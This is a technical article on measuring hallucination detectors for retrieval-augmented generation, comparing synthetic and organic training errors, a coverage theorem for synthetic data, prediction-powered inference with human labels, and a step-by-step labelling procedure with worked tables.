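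The evidence for rewriting is limited to dialogue, and the test that showed its lead over HaluEval had only 312 replies, so chance could account for part of that lead. On BEGIN, where the replies come from four older dialogue systems and the detector has to choose between three labels, rewriting beat the best earlier recipe by only 0.473 to 0.459. But a rewritten reply cost less than a cent, while a human label for a test reply cost 20 cents.

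### When real errors are rare

RAGTruth and the chatbot's replies contain plenty of errors, but a detector may have to find a few faulty texts among many sound ones. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *HalluPeer*, using peer reviews of machine-learning papers. The task resembles a groundedness check in RAG, with the paper as the context and the review as the answer. To make negatives, they had Qwen3-32B alter sentences in human-written reviews according to 205 detailed error types, such as a wrong citation year. They discarded any change that left the meaning intact.

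On synthetic errors, a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B had an F1 of 0.90 for whole reviews, compared with 0.68 for a prompted GPT-5.2. Ready-made detectors did no better than chance. HHEM-2.1-Open, whose training data included RAG hallucinations, classified 51 percent of reviews correctly on a balanced test. So training on short retrieved passages did not prepare it to check a review against a long technical paper.

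Lin and colleagues then had two other models, Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, write the errors for the test. The fine-tuned detector's F1 changed by no more than 2 points. They conclude that the detector doesn't depend on superficial features of the generator's writing. The result makes it unlikely that the detector had learned quirks specific to Qwen, but all three generators are language models that edited human text with the same instructions. A detector that only recognised machine-written sentences in human reviews could also have passed.

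A test on real reviews is more informative because they contain no planted sentences. Two experts read 1,161 reviews from NeurIPS 2024 without seeing any detector's output and found hallucinations in 20. The fine-tuned detectors were trained only on synthetic errors in reviews for a different conference, ICLR 2024. The false alarms and precision in the table are calculated from the published rates.

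| Detector | Errors found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 14 | 388 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16 | 264 | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85% |

The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B found every known error but had a false positive rate of 22.1 percent. It flagged 272 reviews, and about 93 percent of those flags were wrong. In a second check, Lin and colleagues ran a fine-tuned detector on 13,803 real reviews and inspected 200 of the passages it flagged. Only 11 were genuine errors. Some of the false alarms occurred because a reviewer had quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper under review.

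On a balanced synthetic test using NeurIPS reviews, the same detector had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.85, which implies a false positive rate of about 13 percent. If recall and the false positive rate had stayed the same on the real reviews, precision would still have been only about 10 percent, because fewer than 2 percent of those reviews contain an error. Most of the drop in precision therefore comes from the rarity of errors. The detector also performed worse on real reviews, where its false positive rate rose from 13 to 22 percent, but this accounts for much less of the drop.

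Fine-tuning helped both Qwen models, mostly by reducing false alarms. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B raised 85 fewer false alarms and found all 20 errors in the sample, up from 19. That one extra error means little, because with only 20 errors, perfect recall in the sample is compatible with a true recall as low as 83 percent. The reduction in false alarms is much more certain because it is based on more than a thousand reviews.

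Claude Opus 4.7 missed three errors but raised only three false alarms, without training on synthetic negatives. Lin and colleagues suggest using the fine-tuned detector as a first screen and having a person or a stronger model judge the 272 candidates. This would reduce a human checker's reading by 77 percent. If Claude made the final decision, it would presumably miss the same three errors, so the screen would reduce computation without catching more errors.

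### Do organic training errors transfer better?

Detectors trained on organic errors can also transfer poorly, so weak transfer is not necessarily due to the negatives being synthetic. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested detectors that look for signs of error in the internal activations of the model that wrote the answer, rather than comparing the text of the answer with the context.

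Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned five such detectors on RAGTruth's organic errors and tested them on Llama 2 7B's answers to SQuAD questions. The AUCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.55, close to guessing. Detectors trained or tuned on the SQuAD answers and tested on RAGTruth also performed near chance. The SQuAD errors were organic too, although Llama 3 70B labeled them by comparing each answer with the reference.

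That difference in labelling may explain some of the failure. But most of the detectors also failed to transfer between tasks within RAGTruth, where the labelling method is constant. A linear classifier trained on question answering had an AUC of 0.53 on summaries and 0.51 on descriptions of businesses.

A shortcut in RAGTruth helps explain why these detectors had scored well before. For Llama 2 7B, 86 percent of business descriptions contain errors, compared with 52 percent of answers to questions and 46 percent of summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues built a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. Its AUC was 0.71, while the two versions of ReDeEP, a leading detector of this type, had reached 0.73 and 0.75 on the full test set. On question answering alone, the version that Dubanowska and colleagues tested reached 0.64. Organic data can therefore contain shortcuts too,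 and a single score for all of RAGTruth can obscure them.

These results don't apply directly to Granite Guardian or HalluGuard, which take the context and the answer as input. HalluGuard scored well above chance on all 11 parts of LLM-AggreFact after training on web documents. The activation-based detectors' failure shows only that replacing synthetic negatives with real ones doesn't guarantee transfer.

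### What the training data has to cover

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, prove that training on synthetic data is guaranteed to transfer to real data if the same labelling rule applies to both and every kind of case in the real data also occurs in the synthetic data, where it is not too much rarer.

A simplified version of the argument takes one line. Let e(x) be the detector's extra chance of error on case x, compared with the best possible classifier. Let C be the largest value of P(x) / Q(x), the factor by which any case is more common in real data than in synthetic data. Then

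extra error on real data = Σ P(x) e(x) ≤ C × Σ Q(x) e(x) = C × extra error on synthetic data

Suppose that answers with invented details make up 30 percent of real triples but only 3 percent of synthetic ones, so C is 10. A detector with 2 percent extra error on the synthetic data could then have up to 20 percent on the real data, if all its extra mistakes are on answers with invented details. If the recipe never produces invented details, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

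Odunlami and colleagues also prove that, without coverage, a flexible enough model can be nearly perfect on the synthetic data and as wrong as possible on the real cases that the synthetic data leaves out. No amount of synthetic data is enough to distinguish such a model from a good one, because the two differ only on cases that never appear in it. Making the synthetic and real distributions similar on average doesn't solve the problem either, because they can be arbitrarily close by a standard measure of distance and still not overlap.

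Odunlami and colleagues showed that a classifier can do well on synthetic images and still fail on real ones. They used four image generators to recreate photographs of bears and big cats from eight categories, then deliberately trained a classifier on correctly labelled synthetic images and wrongly labelled real ones. Its error rate was at most 0.5 percent on synthetic images and as high as 99.25 percent on real photographs.

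Nobody would produce such a classifier by accident. When Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 different networks in the ordinary way, on synthetic images alone, the networks that did better on synthetic images also tended to do better on real ones. For one generator, synthetic error accounted for 92 percent of the variation in real error. The researchers attribute this to the way neural networks tend to generalise, which the theorem doesn't take into account. The experiments used only images, so the strength of the link for text is unknown.

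The cases IBM's recipe doesn't cover would include the lamp from Sweden and the single unsupported clause in a long answer. Granite Guardian may still catch both, since it started as a general language model and was also trained on human-written entailment pairs. But we couldn't confirm this from a high score on held-out examples from the same recipe. The theorem's assumption of a shared labelling rule can also fail, for example when a "wrong" answer is actually supported, or when ARES and IBM define a relevant answer differently.

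Coverage is hard to verify directly, but a classifier can provide a rough test, because two distributions are completely separate exactly when some classifier can tell them apart without error. Odunlami and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish generated images from photographs, and it was almost always right, even though many of the generated images look photorealistic. A developer could train one to distinguish synthetic negatives from a sample of organic errors. If it separates them easily, the overlap may be poor, although the classifier could be relying on a harmless difference such as punctuation.

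## How far can a few human labels correct the result?

Synthetic test scores can't show how a detector performs on real outputs, so a team has to label some real outputs itself. A few hundred labels are not many for training a detector, but the team can use them to estimate the error in the detector's average verdict and subtract it. ARES, which trains its detectors on swapped and contradictory answers, does this with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference (PPI).

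### Correcting an average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed the method for cases where predictions are plentiful and trusted measurements are scarce. Here the predictions are the detector's verdicts and the measurements are human labels. Let f be 1 if the detector passes an answer as faithful and 0 if it flags it, and let y be the human verdict on the same scale. With N unlabelled outputs and n labelled ones,

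estimated share of faithful answers = (1/N) Σ f − (1/n) Σ (f − y)

where the first sum runs over the unlabelled outputs and the second over the labelled ones. Suppose the detector passes 80 percent of 5,000 unlabelled outputs. On 200 labelled outputs it passes 78 percent, while people accept only 70 percent. It is 8 points too lenient, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 8 = 72 percent. For yes-or-no verdicts, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased at any sample size, as long as both samples come from the same source.

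The 95 percent interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of (f − y) / n + variance of f / N)

Detector verdicts are easy to produce, so N is usually large and the second term is tiny. The width then depends on the number of human labels and on how often the detector and the people disagree about individual answers. With many disagreements, the interval can be wider than one from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) removes this problem by weighting the detector's verdicts, using a weight estimated from the data. A poor detector gets a weight near 0, so the estimate stays close to the human figure of 70 percent.

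The table shows three detectors that all fit the example. Each passes 156 of the 200 labelled answers, while people accept 140.

| Detector's accuracy | Wrongly passed | Wrongly flagged | Margin, plain PPI | Margin, weighted | Equivalent human labels, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 16 | 0 | ±3.9 points | ±3.9 points | 543 |
| 84% | 24 | 8 | ±5.5 points | ±5.1 points | 306 |
| 70% | 38 | 22 | ±7.6 points | ±6.2 points | 211 |
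| No detector | – | – | ±6.4 points | ±6.4 points | 200 |

The last column uses a formula from Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*:

equivalent labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Here ρ is the correlation between the detector's verdicts and the human ones. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a detector below 0.2. In simulations, a ρ² of 0.4 made each human label as useful as about one and a half labels without a detector. The 84 percent detector has a ρ² of 0.36, just below the recommended level. The 70 percent detector has a ρ² of 0.05 and saves the team only 11 labels.

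An average can be corrected even when single verdicts are unreliable, because its error depends only on the difference between the two kinds of mistake. If the 84 percent detector errs at the same rates on the 5,000 unlabelled outputs, it wrongly passes about 600 and wrongly flags about 200. PPI lowers the count of faithful answers by about 400 but doesn't identify any of the 800 wrong verdicts. A team can therefore report how often its system is unfaithful, but it can't reliably warn users about individual answers.

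### What ARES's tests establish

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested groundedness on two sets of human-labelled answers, one of dialogue replies based on Wikipedia passages (Wizard of Wikipedia) and one of news summaries (CNN/DM). The last two rows are calculated from the published figures, assuming the detector was as accurate on the labelled sample as on the rest.

| | Wizard of Wikipedia | CNN/DM |
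|---|---|---|
| Answers scored | 707 | 510 |
| Human labels for the correction | 200 | 200 |
| Detector's accuracy | 62.5% | 84.0% |
| Estimated share of faithful answers | 0.478 | 0.835 |
| True share | 0.458 | 0.859 |
| Margin from the human labels alone | ±6.9 points | ±4.8 points |
| Margin from plain PPI | ±7.0 to 9.3 points | ±5.4 to 6.5 points |

The two estimates are off by 2.0 and 2.4 points, even though the detector was wrong about more than a third of the dialogue replies. But this accuracy came mostly from the human labels. In both cases, 200 labels alone would have given a narrower interval than plain PPI. On CNN/DM, a rule that passed every summary would have been right 85.9 percent of the time, slightly more often than the trained detector. Both errors are also well within the margins of error, so the estimates could easily have been further off.

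Most of the other tests concern ranking. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built nine mock RAG systems from each of six datasets, with success rates from 70 to 90 percent in steps of 2.5 points. They measured how well ARES recovered the order with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

With 300 human labels, ARES ranked nine systems with a Kendall's tau between 0.83 and 1.0 for context relevance and between 0.78 and 1.0 for answer relevance. Saad-Falcon and colleagues count anything above 0.9 as a success. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so a ranking with one pair in the wrong order scores 0.94, and a ranking with two scores 0.89.

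The mock systems' failures are passages and answers sampled from the same Wikipedia document or from a random one, rather than errors a real system made. They are much like the negatives that trained the detectors, so the high scores show that ARES can count failures similar to those in its training data. The mock systems also don't test groundedness, because the six datasets have no human-labelled hallucinations.

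In a further test on ten real RAG systems, τ was 0.82 to 1.0 for context relevance and at least 0.96 for answer relevance. The reference label for each answer was based on whether it contained the dataset's correct answer, so this test doesn't cover groundedness either.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues conclude that ARES needs at least 150 human labels. On Natural Questions, τ for context relevance was 0.44 with 100 labels, 0.72 with 150 and 0.89 with 300. With 150 labels, τ exceeded 0.9 in only one of the six rankings they tested, so 150 is a bare minimum for telling apart systems this similar. Replacing the human labels with 500 from GPT-4 lowered τ in five of six rankings. The correction then also moves the average towards GPT-4's judgements, including its mistakes, rather than towards human judgements.

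Detectors ranked systems poorly when the new data differed too much from their training data. Those trained on English questions had a τ of 0.33 on other languages and 0.28 on computer code. But a detector moved from Natural Questions to the fact-checking dataset FEVER had a τ of 0.89 for answer relevance, although it was right on only 28.4 percent of items. A detector that is far too strict could produce that result. If it passes 10 percent of good answers and no bad ones, it is right on 28 percent of items from a system with 80 percent good answers. It still ranks a system with 90 percent good answers above one with 70 percent, because it passes 9 percent of the first system's answers and 7 percent of the second's. If a detector's verdicts are barely related to whether answers are good, as may be the case on code, its scores can't rank systems reliably.

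### Labels from one system don't carry over to another

PPI assumes that the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same source, and that the detector was built without the labelled outputs. ARES fits neither assumption well. The label counts suggest that all nine mock systems shared one set of 300 labels. If so, the plain formula would shift every score by the same amount without changing the order, so it is unclear what produced the improvement in most rankings that Saad-Falcon and colleagues report. ARES also uses the labelled set to decide when to stop training the detector, which could make the measured error slightly too small.

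The error depends on how good the system is. The 84 percent detector in the example passes 94 percent of faithful answers and 40 percent of unfaithful ones. Suppose the team switches to a model whose answers are faithful 90 percent of the time. The detector now passes 89 percent of answers, so its estimate is about 1 point too low instead of 8 points too high. If the team still subtracted 8 points, it would get 81 percent and underestimate the new model by 9 points.

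Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that avoids this particular mistake:

share of faithful answers = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of answers that the detector passes, q₁ is the share of faithful answers it passes, and q₀ is the share of unfaithful answers it flags. With p = 0.889, q₀ = 0.60 and q₁ = 0.943, the formula gives the correct value, 0.90. It works as long as q₀ and q₁ stay the same. A new model may make subtler errors that the detector misses more often, which lowers q₀, and the team then needs new labels for this method too.

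A detector can give a misleading comparison of two systems even if it agrees closely with people. In a simulation by Arawjo, a judge scores long responses too high, and a new prompt makes responses better but shorter. The judge's scores agree well with human scores (0.83, where 1 is perfect), yet it rates the two prompts as equal. After a correction based on 15 labelled items per prompt, the new prompt is ahead by 1.43 points out of 25, close to the true gain of 1.5. A faithfulness detector that scores long answers too low could also distort a comparison.

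### Can synthetic questions rank RAG systems?

If real questions are scarce, a team may also generate the questions for its test. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) checked whether such tests rank systems in the same order as tests that use questions from people. They used SQuAD, ASQA (a set of ambiguous questions), and two collections of questions that users had asked chatbots at the software company Pega. For each of the four datasets, GPT-4o wrote 100 questions and answers from the same documents.

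One experiment compared four retriever settings, such as fetching one, five or ten chunks of text. The other kept the retriever fixed and compared up to five language models. The table gives the average τ between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

| Score used for ranking | Retriever settings | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Answer relevance | 0.67 | 0.05 |
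| Context precision (whether relevant chunks rank first) | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Word overlap with the reference answer (BLEU) | 0.84 | −0.35 |

Most rankings of retriever settings were similar for synthetic and human questions. For faithfulness, τ was at least 0.67 on all four datasets, though with only four settings a random order would reach that one time in six on any one dataset. Context precision was the exception, because the top chunk was usually enough to answer a synthetic question but often not a human one. Rankings of language models were unreliable. For faithfulness, τ was 1.0 on SQuAD but 0 and −0.2 on the Pega data, which was the closest to ordinary use.

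van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the synthetic questions were simpler and more specific, and that GPT-4o's questions and answers may favour GPT-4o. The second explanation can't account for everything, since faithfulness scores don't use the reference answer. The study is also small, and it tests the questions rather than the labels. GPT-4o mini scored faithfulness in both rankings without a human check. A team can reasonably tune the number of chunks on synthetic questions, but it should choose its language model on questions from its users.

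### Human labels as examples for a judge

Human labels can also improve individual verdicts. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao et al., 2025) presents a method called FaithJudge. An LLM judge reads other models' responses to the same source, with the errors people marked in them, before it judges a new response.

The main test used FaithBench, which has 75 articles and ten summaries of each, all by different models. The articles are hard cases, chosen because existing detectors disagreed on them. For each summary, the judge saw the other nine summaries of the same article with their annotations. Its balanced accuracy was 84.0 percent, while the best judge without examples reached 68.8 percent. These figures leave out errors that the annotators considered harmless or doubtful. When those are counted as errors, accuracy was 77.6 percent with examples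 and 65.2 percent without. On question answering in RAGTruth, the gain was smaller, from 81.6 to 85.4 percent.

FaithJudge also ranked the ten models more accurately than Vectara's older leaderboard, which uses a small trained detector. It ordered 6 of the 45 pairs of models differently from the human labels, compared with 16 for the older leaderboard. It still missed 74 of the 396 summaries with clear errors and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 faithful ones. When given more examples from the same article, it caught more errors but raised slightly more false alarms.

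Short-answer seeds can't easily produce some of the errors it finds. In an example from Tamber and colleagues, an article describes a chemical as "reportedly carcinogenic" and a summary calls it carcinogenic. The same summary says that a plant moved from Xiamen, when the article says only that the plant was originally planned for Xiamen.

The examples are organic errors, but Tamber and colleagues don't compare them with synthetic ones about the same articles. They may help because they concern the same source. When Chen and colleagues added three examples to a judge's prompt on TRIVIA+, the judge's F1 barely changed. FaithJudge also needs annotated responses to the same source, so a team can use it to test each new model on a fixed set of questions and documents, but not to check live answers based on documents that nobody has annotated.

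### A procedure for a team

The team should start with a random sample of its own system's answers to real questions, with the retrieved context attached. Arawjo suggests at least 30 labels per system, but if 70 percent of answers are faithful, 30 labels alone leave a margin of error of 16 points. A sample of 300 is more useful. People should label each answer without seeing the detector's output and record the type of any error.

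Half of the sample is for setting the detector's threshold. A threshold from synthetic data, or the usual 0.5, may suit real outputs badly because their errors and scores are distributed differently. Suppose that 45 of the 150 answers in this half are unfaithful, and the detector gives these invented results:

| Flag if the risk is above | Unfaithful answers flagged, of 45 | Faithful answers flagged, of 105 | Precision |
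|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27 | 6 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 36 | 18 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 41 | 42 | 49% |

If a person reviews every flagged answer, a threshold of 0.2 may be the best choice, since a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check. If the system automatically withholds flagged answers, 0.2 would block 40 percent of the faithful ones, and 0.9 is safer. These numbers are rough, because an observed recall of 41 out of 45 is compatible with a true recall of 79 to 96 percent. When errors are rare, a random sample contains too few of them to set a threshold. The team can then label extra answers that the detector scores as risky, but it should keep these out of the random sample, which has to represent the whole system.

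The team uses the other half for measurement, after fixing the threshold. Testing on the answers that set the threshold would make the detector look better than it is. The team can use the weighted form of PPI to combine these labels with the detector's verdicts on all its unlabelled outputs, and report the share of faithful answers with a confidence interval. For context relevance, people may label single passages while the team reports a score per question, such as the share of relevant passages among the top five. Plain PPI doesn't handle that mismatch, but *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to it.

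The team should break down the detector's results by error type. A detector that catches 36 of 45 errors has a recall of 80 percent, but it might have caught all 8 contradictions, 23 of 25 invented details and only 5 of 12 overstatements. The team should report counts as well as percentages, since 5 of 12 is compatible with a true recall of 19 to 68 percent.

Evaluators need to label a new sample after switching to a new language model or making a major change to the prompt, the search component or the document collection, because both the share of faithful answers and the kinds of error may change. The old labels remain useful as a fixed test for the detector, but they no longer describe the current system.
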